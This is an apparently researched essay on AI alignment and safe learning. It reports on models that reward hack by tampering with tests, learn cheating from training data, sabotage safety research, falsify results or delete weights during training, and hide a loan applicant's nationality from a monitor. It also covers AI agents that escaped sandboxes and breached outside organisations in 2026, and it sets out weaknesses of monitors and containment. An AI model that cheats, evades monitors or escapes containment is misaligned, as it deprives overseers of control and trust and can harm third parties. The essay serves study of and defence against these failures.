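A language model may learn to cheat from its training data instead of discovering an exploit itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) introduces a task in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checks its answer. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on worked solutions from another model. When as few as 1 percent of these solutions involved cheating, the new model learned to cheat too. The cheating came back during reinforcement learning, which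 strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that after a model learned to cheat in coding environments from the company's production training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts to sabotage safety research. The researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating worked. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated. Because the researchers chose environments they knew to be vulnerable, the study does not establish how often ordinary training would have this effect.

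### Learning rules from one-bit warnings

If the observed reward lacks information about harm, designers can supply it separately, as they do in a constrained Markov decision process. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested how little information is enough. His method, EPO-Safe, changes a short list of written rules in the model's prompt, not the model's weights. The model plays three episodes and receives one bit after each step, indicating whether that action was dangerous but not why. It then looks for patterns in the warnings and rewrites its rules. Gallego repeated this for three rounds, with three seeds each.

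In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down into a corner, where it gets stuck, earns an observed reward of 45 and a hidden reward of 35. Pushing it sideways takes longer and earns 43 on both measures. With EPO-Safe, the median runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached a hidden reward of 43, and the rules correctly described entering the box's cell from the north as dangerous and from the west as safe. In Absent Supervisor, Gemini reached the full 41 points. Gallego writes that Claude did too, but his table lists a median of 25 for Claude, with runs between 17 and 41.

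He also claims that reflecting on reward alone makes models less safe. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reward-only version reported "No safety warnings" after every episode, including the dangerous ones, and this false reassurance could explain some of the harm. In Boat Race, Claude's median observed reward under this version was −5, while completing laps earned 10 in the shorter episodes of this test. A model whose observed and hidden rewards both fall is playing the game worse rather than reward hacking.

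When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, hidden reward fell by 15 percent on average, but by 59 percent in Absent Supervisor. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse. The warnings came from a program that knew the hidden reward, whereas in an office someone would have to recognise the harm. Since the model learns from a warning only after doing something dangerous, the method suits minor harms, such as a box stuck in a corner, better than serious ones, such as a flooded office.

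### Harm that no reward asked for

During training, a model can also do damage that earns it no reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Missing Half*, using reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems where a computer runs the model's code. They wrote 108 system prompts that gave the model a possible motive for harm. One explained that a file recorded the model's accuracy and that developers might abandon the model if it did badly. A third of the prompts asked for the harmful act outright, a third hinted at it, and a third gave only background information. The researchers then checked the model's code for harmful acts such as falsifying results, deleting another model's weights or using up the computer's memory.

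With background information alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4 percent of training runs, while the other seven models ranged from 3.3 to 29.2 percent. Models that reasoned at length before answering had the lowest rates, apparently because they focused on the programming problem and ignored the system prompt. They lost this advantage when they had to find the problem in a set of files, one of which contained the same background information. The rate of harmful behavior for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model then rose from 3.3 to 84.2 percent.

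These percentages count a run as harmful if it contains at least one harmful output. If each run produced 1,000 outputs, an average of one harmful output in about 730 would produce a score of about 74 percent. That rate is still too high if a single output can delete a file with no backup, but it does not mean that the model misbehaved most of the time. The prompts were also written to encourage harmful outputs.

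In a longer test with a prompt that called for leaking data, the model tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so rewarding only correct code quickly reduced the leaks, though not to zero. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following instructions, the leaks became more common. Zhang and colleagues warn that an isolated computing environment, or *sandbox*, is only a partial safeguard. A program that uses up memory or disk space can ruin a training run without leaving the sandbox.

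### Rewarding only plans that an overseer can follow

A capable agent may find a harmful plan that no overseer recognises, and neither warnings nor a better reward model would then catch it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive to learn such plans. Their method is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. In place of the expected return, MONA maximises

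present reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The optimisation itself looks only one step ahead, as if the discount factor were zero.

In one of the test environments, an agent must push a box into a hole. This earns 1 point, and the episode ends when a camera sees the box in the hole. The agent can score twice by first pushing another box in front of the camera. Ordinary training reinforces this first push because it leads to a second point. Under MONA, later points don't reinforce the push, so the agent has no reason to learn it unless the overseer approves of blocking the camera.

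Two other tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but did not let the reward for the code affect how the model learned to write tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

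In the second experiment, the model removed an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In this artificial dataset, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. Over five runs, ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which a monitor did not detect. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality did not change the decisions. The monitor may have had little to do with why the model concealed nationality, however. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded open mentions of nationality, and the model still concealed it.

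MONA works only if approval does not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the task, the model learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the reward hacking returned. MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as flattering a user or writing code that just prints the expected answers, and it misses good plans that no overseer would have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, where they think closer monitoring is a better first response.

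### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model left its sandbox, and had moved resources to safety.

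A second pause followed in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet during a training run. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted evaluation of its most capable models as well as training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. It now bars internet access during frontier training.

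Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

| Incident | Setting | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | Containment, and also the objective if METR is right about the scoring |
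| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Evaluations | Containment |
| OpenAI, September | Training run | Containment, and also exploration, because the model was still learning |

A limit on harm during learning would not have applied to the July incidents, because a model is not learning while it is being evaluated. The public accounts of the September incident do not show what reward, if any, the model would have received, so they are not enough to determine whether its objective was also at fault.

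Containment is also hard for outsiders to check. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, ran a pilot review earlier in the year and found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

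## Is alignment a problem of robustness to distribution shift?

Many of the agents in earlier sections behaved well until something changed. The reward model that favoured floods of polish was accurate on the photographs it learned from, and the CoinRun agent collected its coin until researchers moved it. Cases like these suggest that alignment is mostly a matter of keeping behaviour right as conditions change. The argument has three premises:

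1. People's feedback settles the objective only for the kinds of behaviour they have judged.
2. Optimisation and deployment take the agent beyond those kinds of behaviour.
3. The serious errors happen there.

If all three are true, alignment is mostly a problem of robustness to distribution shift, and researchers could expect methods for one to solve most of the other.

### Who holds the view and who doesn't

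In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut (2026) presents distribution shift as one useful way, among others, to look at AI safety. An AI system presumably behaved well in training, or nobody would have deployed it, so if it does harm in deployment, the cause is probably some difference between training and deployment. He counts the change from being supervised by people to being unsupervised as a shift, so the argument also covers an agent that only pretends to be aligned while people watch.

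Carlsmith, in an essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An advanced system has to reject catastrophic options, but developers can't safely offer it real ones as a test. Training has to use safe situations, so the dangerous ones will always be new to the system. He adds that the more capable a system is, the fewer tests of it are safe. *Training AI to do alignment research* describes a similar gap in feedback, where developers have to rely on agents to generalise from tasks that are easy to grade to tasks that are hard to grade. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) makes a weaker claim, that learning under distribution shift is one of alignment's primary challenges.

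Amodei and colleagues put wrong objectives and distribution shift in different classes of problem. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work for linking shift to safety only by informal analogy. They use exact definitions to relate the two, but only for security, fairness, trustworthiness and wider access to AI research, so the link to learned objectives remains informal.

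### Wrong judgements about familiar behaviour

People can mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour even when they observe it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people trained a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and people rewarded it. The policy failed in the same situations where it had received feedback, so the failure did not require a distribution shift.

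Suppose the cleaning robot can deal with a stain by scrubbing, which leaves a faint mark, or by putting a rug over it. Raters see plenty of photographs of both. They give the rug 0.9 and the faint mark 0.8, but if they knew what was under the rug they would give it 0.2. Let R be the true reward, H the average rating people would give if the designers collected unlimited ratings, and R̂ the learned reward. The error in the learned reward has two parts:

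R̂ − R = (R̂ − H) + (H − R)

More ratings of the robot's current behavior shrink the first part but don't change the second, which is 0.7 for the rug. A robot with a perfect model of its raters therefore covers every stain, with a regret of 0.6. Amodei and colleagues similarly define a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

A defender of the claim could also call this a distribution shift, from what people say after a glance at a photograph to what they would say after lifting the rug. That keeps the claim true by widening the definition, but the methods for handling distribution shift still wouldn't work, because reweighting the photographs can't show what is under the rug.

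Errors in judging an AI's behaviour during training can also make it behave badly in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith lists inaccurate evaluation as a separate difficulty, partly because an AI rewarded for undetected cheating may acquire motives that generalise badly. He thinks it is an open question which flaws in training lead to which dangers later. Ngo and colleagues worry that penalising the misbehaviour people catch may teach a policy what kinds of misbehaviour they miss.

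### What testing filters out

The over-optimisation experiments support the second premise well, but developers can reduce the effect of the shift by collecting new ratings as the policy changes. If no single mistake does much harm, the shift then causes only temporary losses, and the remaining question is whether the ratings are right. Collecting new ratings does not help when one mistake can flood the office.

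A selection effect in Plaut's argument makes the third premise look stronger than it is. Designers usually fix the failures they see in testing, so the failures that remain in deployment tend to involve something new. That would be true even if the designers had spent most of their time correcting the objective. Counting deployment failures is therefore a poor way to measure how much of alignment is a problem of robustness.

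Testing also misses failures that occur without any distribution shift. If a robot breaks something once in 5,000 jobs, 1,000 test jobs will probably show no breakage, but over a million jobs in identical offices, it will break about 200 things. Plaut accepts that his account does not cover failures that are too rare to notice, or that are noticed and tolerated. It also does not cover harm that arises between agents that each behave safely alone.

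Disagreement between people is another exception. Even if the designers knew exactly how many staff want the cardboard models kept, and that this would never change, they would still have to decide what the robot should do.

### Who draws the ambiguity set

A robust method protects only against the differences in its ambiguity set. Liu, Tang and colleagues note that different sets give different methods. Choosing a set is especially hard when the uncertainty is about the objective. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients, and then finds a vase there. The training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

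If the designers put every conceivable reward function in the set, every action, including standing still, is disastrous under at least one of them, so comparing worst cases no longer helps to choose between actions. For the method to be useful, the designers have to leave some reward functions out, which takes knowledge of what people want.

Watanabe (2026), in *The Off-Support Barrier*, formalises part of this difficulty. Two networks can agree on every input that the training distribution could produce and differ on others. Reweighting training examples without adding new kinds of input therefore cannot determine how a network behaves on inputs the distribution could not produce. This fits the maze experiments, where training could amplify very rare mazes, but somebody had to make the cheese movable when there were none to amplify. Watanabe only sketches the proof, and it concerns what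 the data logically determine. In practice, networks often generalise sensibly because training favours some solutions over others. He also points out that formal verification can check a stated property but does not identify which property matters.

An agent might instead recognize an unfamiliar situation without anybody listing it beforehand. Plaut reports a follow-up to his group's CoinRun experiment in which the agent could ask a mentor to take over for the rest of a level. Sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, did no better than asking at random. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when it gave no action a high probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed chance at every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer it went without finding the coin. The second rule works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.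 Moving the coin affects whether the agent has done its job but barely changes the image, and Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because this change is subtler than those that researchers who study such detectors usually consider.

The designers may still know something general that helps the robot. Amodei and colleagues observe that people have arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Suppose the robot assumes that disturbing an unfamiliar object is worth −1 with probability 0.75 and +1 with probability 0.25. The expected value is −0.5, so the robot should go round the vase if the detour reduces its reward by less than 0.5, even though nobody told it about vases.

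Penalizing an agent for changing its environment requires a measure of change. Amodei and colleagues warn that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designers describe the state. Designers can therefore use such a penalty without listing every valuable object, but they still have to decide which kinds of change count.

### Better skills and a wrong goal

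Treating alignment as robustness can also hide a case where improving an agent makes things worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models: one predicts the results of its actions and the other scores them. Improving the predictions normally makes the agent more competent in new situations, but it may also make the agent better at reaching the wrong result if the scores are biased.

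Suppose the cleaning robot's reward model gives a flooded floor 1 and the best ordinary floor 0.9, though the flooded floor's true reward is 0. The robot wrongly believes that its polish valve jams half the time, which would leave the floor dirty and score 0. It therefore expects only 0.5 from trying to flood the floor, so it cleans properly and earns a true reward of 0.9. Once engineers correct its belief about the valve, it expects 1 from flooding, so it floods the floor and earns a true reward of 0.

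Mikulik (2019) argues in *2-D Robustness* that robustness has two axes, capabilities and alignment. Robust capabilities are good only to the extent that alignment is equally robust, and people might prefer some systems to become confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

One axis of that picture is robustness of the goal, which offers a reply to Ngo and colleagues' argument. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the pursuit of a wrong objective in new conditions as a kind of robustness failure, with different risks from the usual kind. Designers can also train for robustness of the goal. The regret theorems, for example, bound the return an agent loses from pursuing a wrong goal as well as from acting incompetently.

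The reply succeeds against a general ban on robustness methods, but it justifies less use of them than it seems to. Those theorems assume that the reward is correct. The polish robot's reward is wrong, so training the robot to pursue it more reliably would only cause more floods.

It is also hard to tell whether a method has made an agent's goal or its capabilities more robust. *2-D Robustness* says there is no obvious way to measure either. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also found failures of goal and capability hard to separate, and judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak at the time. Later experiments separate the two more cleanly, though mostly in small games. The review adds that an agent whose capabilities fail along with its goal is unlikely to be deployed. If so, agents deployed with a wrong goal will tend to be competent.

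### When the agent chooses its own shift

Safe exploration can also be reduced to robustness. An agent can predict the effects of its actions only where it has data, and accidents happen when exploration takes it beyond that data. This reduction works better for safe exploration than for alignment. A cleaning robot with a correct objective and perfect beliefs would never put a wet mop in a socket, but perfect beliefs would not stop a robot from covering stains with rugs if its objective favored doing so.

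Robust methods usually treat distribution shift as something that happens to the agent. *AI Alignment* distinguishes such shifts from those an AI system causes through its own behaviour. Shah and colleagues studied a shift of the second kind in their game with apples and shields, where the agent destroyed the monsters and so made shields useless. Exploration can also cause shift, because an exploring agent seeks out unfamiliar situations.

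The set of models the robot should guard against, called the ambiguity set, changes as the robot collects data. The set after t rounds, 𝒫ₜ, depends on the data so far, which depend on the policies the robot ran, which depended on the earlier sets. It is not enough for each set to be likely to contain the true model, because the small chances of missing it add up over many rounds.

More trips past the vase narrow the range of plausible fall rates, so that part of the set shrinks. But learning also changes what the robot can do. If it learns to open doors, it can reach a server room that the designers left out of the set because the robot couldn't get there before.

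Amodei and colleagues suggest discouraging an agent from entering positions where it could easily do damage. For example, a robot should not take a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water. They consider penalising *empowerment*, which measures how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry about its future state. However, empowerment measures precision of control more than impact. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as at most one bit, because the agent either presses it or doesn't. An agent penalised for empowerment might even destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

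### Holding the distribution fixed

A thought experiment helps to separate these problems. The agent is trained on exactly the mix of situations in which it fails, with as much feedback as it needs, collected in the same way as before, and the question is whether it still fails. Whoever judges the result has to be more careful than the original raters, because an agent that has learned to fool them would otherwise pass.

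| What the robot does | Does it persist? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubs the clean doormat and ignores coffee in the kitchen | No | Train it in offices with messes in other places |
| Covers stains with a rug | Yes | Have raters lift the rug, or reward the robot for what an inspection finds |
| Throws out models that one person in ten wants to keep | Yes | Decide whose wishes count where, and record who gave each rating |

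Robustness to distribution shift would solve only the doormat robot's problem. A bigger ambiguity set over photographs would not help the rug robot. For the third robot, the careful judges would disagree with one another, which suggests that the designers need to make a decision rather than an estimate.

The answer can depend on which distribution the designers hold fixed. If they keep the offices the same, the polish robot still floods floors. If they keep training the reward model on people's ratings of the floors the robot now produces, the flooding stops, because people dislike flooded floors once they see them. The relevant distribution is that of the inputs to the component that failed, in this case the reward model. The remedy is to collect ratings of new floors as the policy changes.

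A failure can also persist because the network is too simple or because training never found the better behaviour. The designers can check for this by comparing R̂ with H. If the learned reward matches the raters but the robot still earns little reward, the fault lies in the learning, not the ratings.

Designers can run this test on rugs and doormats, where failures are tolerable, but they can't repeat a catastrophe a thousand times to see whether more feedback would have prevented it. An agent that behaves well only when observed would also pass the test for as long as they were watching.

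## Research programmes and the assumptions each one tests

Few research programmes address value alignment, robustness and safe exploration together. Most researchers try to do without one assumption that other methods make, and keep the rest. The four most important assumptions are that designers know the objective, that the agent's model of the world is right, that training covers the situations the agent will face in use, and that an agent's behaviour reveals its goal.

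### Agents that don't know the objective

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, aims to turn AI research towards systems that provably benefit people. Its best-known work, including inverse reward design and the cooperative game about paperclips and staples, makes the agent uncertain about what people want. The proofs depend on two assumptions: that the agent's prior includes the true objective, and that its model of how people choose is reasonably accurate. Later work by Plaut, Zhu and Russell relies instead on a mentor the agent can ask for help.

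### Guarantees when the world model may be wrong

Andreas Krause's safe-learning group at ETH Zurich has been dropping assumptions about the world one by one since it helped to develop SafeOpt in 2015. SafeMDP required an exact model of where each action leads. ActSafe learns this model from data, and SPiDR and SOOPER start from simulators that may be wrong. In all of this work, the researchers supplied the measure of harm themselves.

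The US National Science Foundation began its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, with partial funding from Open Philanthropy. In its call for proposals, the foundation warned that a fixed test set gives little assurance under new conditions, and asked researchers to establish safety on data from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. This requires deciding how pessimistic the conditions should be, which is the problem of choosing an ambiguity set.

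Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to make mathematical proof practical on a much larger scale. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she wrote as the programme's director in May 2026, describes how this would work. People and AI agents would write a mathematical model of a system and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The agents would then look for a *certificate*, which is evidence that the system meets the specification.

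One kind of certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state in the model. V is never negative, it is at least 1 in every harmful state, and from any harmless state, its expected value at the next step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most V's value at the start. If V is 0.02 at the cleaning robot's dock, the robot has at most a 2 percent chance of ever doing harm, as long as the model is right. An AI system can do the hard part, finding V, and a small, trusted program can check it.

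If someone waxes the corridor, V may start to rise on average, in which case the 2 percent limit no longer holds. Ammann wants models that can also express uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown, and monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. She also notes that as proofs get easier, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully.

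In 2024 ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, and the agency has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2 million to £3.5 million for teams that build or attack verified defences.

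Software is a sensible place to start because engineers can describe a program far more exactly than an office. But starting there postpones much of the work of testing whether a formal model can describe the physical world accurately enough.

### Situations that training leaves out

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have mostly studied wrong specifications and misgeneralized goals. They built the AI Safety Gridworlds and described an agent that followed a bad partner from sphere to sphere. Their more recent method, MONA, removes the incentive to learn plans that an overseer wouldn't approve, rather than trying to make training cover every situation.

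OpenAI has relied more on finding failures through use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks, and they saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This approach works when the harm from the first occurrence of a failure is tolerable.

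### Agents whose behaviour may mislead

An agent that behaves well only while people watch would pass any test of behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds research on this problem through its Alignment Project. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. Research on the first goal can succeed without anyone knowing the system's objectives.

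The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports over 800 applications, so about one in 13 succeeded. The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026 but now says a similar round is unlikely this year.

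Griffin lists LawZero among the recipients. Yoshua Bengio founded this non-profit in 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could also estimate the probability that another agent's proposed action will do harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. It would then be a shield that relies on a learned model, so its estimates would have to be accurate for unfamiliar actions.

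Anthropic's researchers have studied the same problem by auditing models with planted behaviours and by examining how cheating learned in training spreads.

### Safety cases for training

Engineers in safety-critical industries write *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, after its agents had broken out of their test environments, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases for training too. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

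The proposal brings the main concern of safe exploration, harm during learning, to language models. But where SafeMDP has a proof, OpenAI would have a written argument that people review. The argument has to cover three safeguards:

- **Alignment training.** AI agents and human reviewers look for flawed training environments, so that the run doesn't reward hacking. Developers also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
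- **Containment.** Developers isolate the model and use versions of it to attack their own systems, looking for ways out.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to cheat while writing reasoning that looks innocent.

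*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process in the most detail. A colleague of the people who wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new security flaw undermines the argument, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on it. After a serious incident, investigators repeat parts of the training to find the cause, and the company publishes what they found.

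Monitors that rarely miss a dangerous action also raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 in a million actions are dangerous, and a monitor catches almost all of them but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions. Staff then get about 100 false alarms for every real one. Runs keep pausing if staff respond slowly, and staff who get used to dismissing alarms may dismiss a real one.

How quickly staff can stop a model also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes measures under which OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent that issues one command a second could issue 3,600 in that hour. By November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI could stop a model's further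 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this shortens only the last step. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks that carrying it out in full would be a great improvement. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of the split, along with OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the team.

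A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed shared capability limits, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, a serious difficulty that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company says it did independently of any security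 incident.

| Programme | What it tries to do without | What it still needs | Funding | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | A known objective | A suitable prior, or a good mentor | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Krause's group, ETH Zurich | A correct world model | A correct measure of harm | Unconfirmed | Published new work in 2026 |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | A correct world model | Pessimistic enough test conditions | About $20m at launch; later awards unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
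| ARIA Safeguarded AI | Trust in unverified AI output | An accurate model and the right specification | £59m | Running until the end of 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | Training that covers every situation | Overseers who can judge plans | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Alignment Project | Behaviour that reveals the goal | Differs between projects | Over £27m | Closed to applications |
| LawZero | Behaviour that reveals the goal | Accurate estimates of harm | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
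| OpenAI training safety | Reliably aligned models during training | Containment and monitors that work | Unconfirmed | Safety cases introduced, by its own account |
| Anthropic training safety | Behaviour that reveals the goal | Auditors who can find hidden behaviour | Unconfirmed | Pretraining delayed by six weeks; current training rules unconfirmed |

### Where the programmes overlap and disagree

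These programmes share money and people. OpenAI, Anthropic and ARIA all support the Alignment Project. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Bengio and Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, on the project's advisory board. The project therefore depends partly on AI companies, even though it funds research outside them.

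The main disagreement over method is about how much anyone can prove. Krause's group and ARIA want guarantees that follow from stated assumptions, and accept that these guarantees cover only systems they can model. OpenAI works with models that nobody can describe precisely enough for this, so it uses several layers of protection and expects some to fail. The two approaches are compatible. For example, a proof about a software component can strengthen a sandbox, although it doesn't show anything about the goals of the model inside.

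Researchers also disagree about what a well-aligned agent would achieve. The Berkeley work aims for an agent that serves people better as it learns more about what they want. OpenAI's leaders argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, so they also want to limit capability. LawZero would rather build a system without goals.

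Among these programmes, the link that seems to get the least work is safe exploration by an agent that is still learning what counts as harm. Krause's group limits harm during learning but starts with a known cost. The Berkeley researchers infer what people want, but usually in settings where a mistake along the way does little damage. A robot that had to do both would keep a set 𝒞 of plausible cost functions and choose a policy π that satisfies

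maximum over C in 𝒞 of J_C(π) ≤ d

More trips past the vase would teach the robot how often the vase falls, but they wouldn't make 𝒞 any smaller. Suppose the robot finds one unfamiliar piece of cardboard a day, which could be rubbish or an architect's model, and is allowed to destroy at most 0.02 models a day on average. However long it trains, it can throw out only 2 percent of the pieces until somebody tells it which ones matter.

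ARIA addresses a similar problem in its research on how the people a system affects can agree on acceptable risks and revise a specification as they learn more. That research is mainly about formal specifications, though, and a robot learning by trial and error would need the answers while it was already operating.
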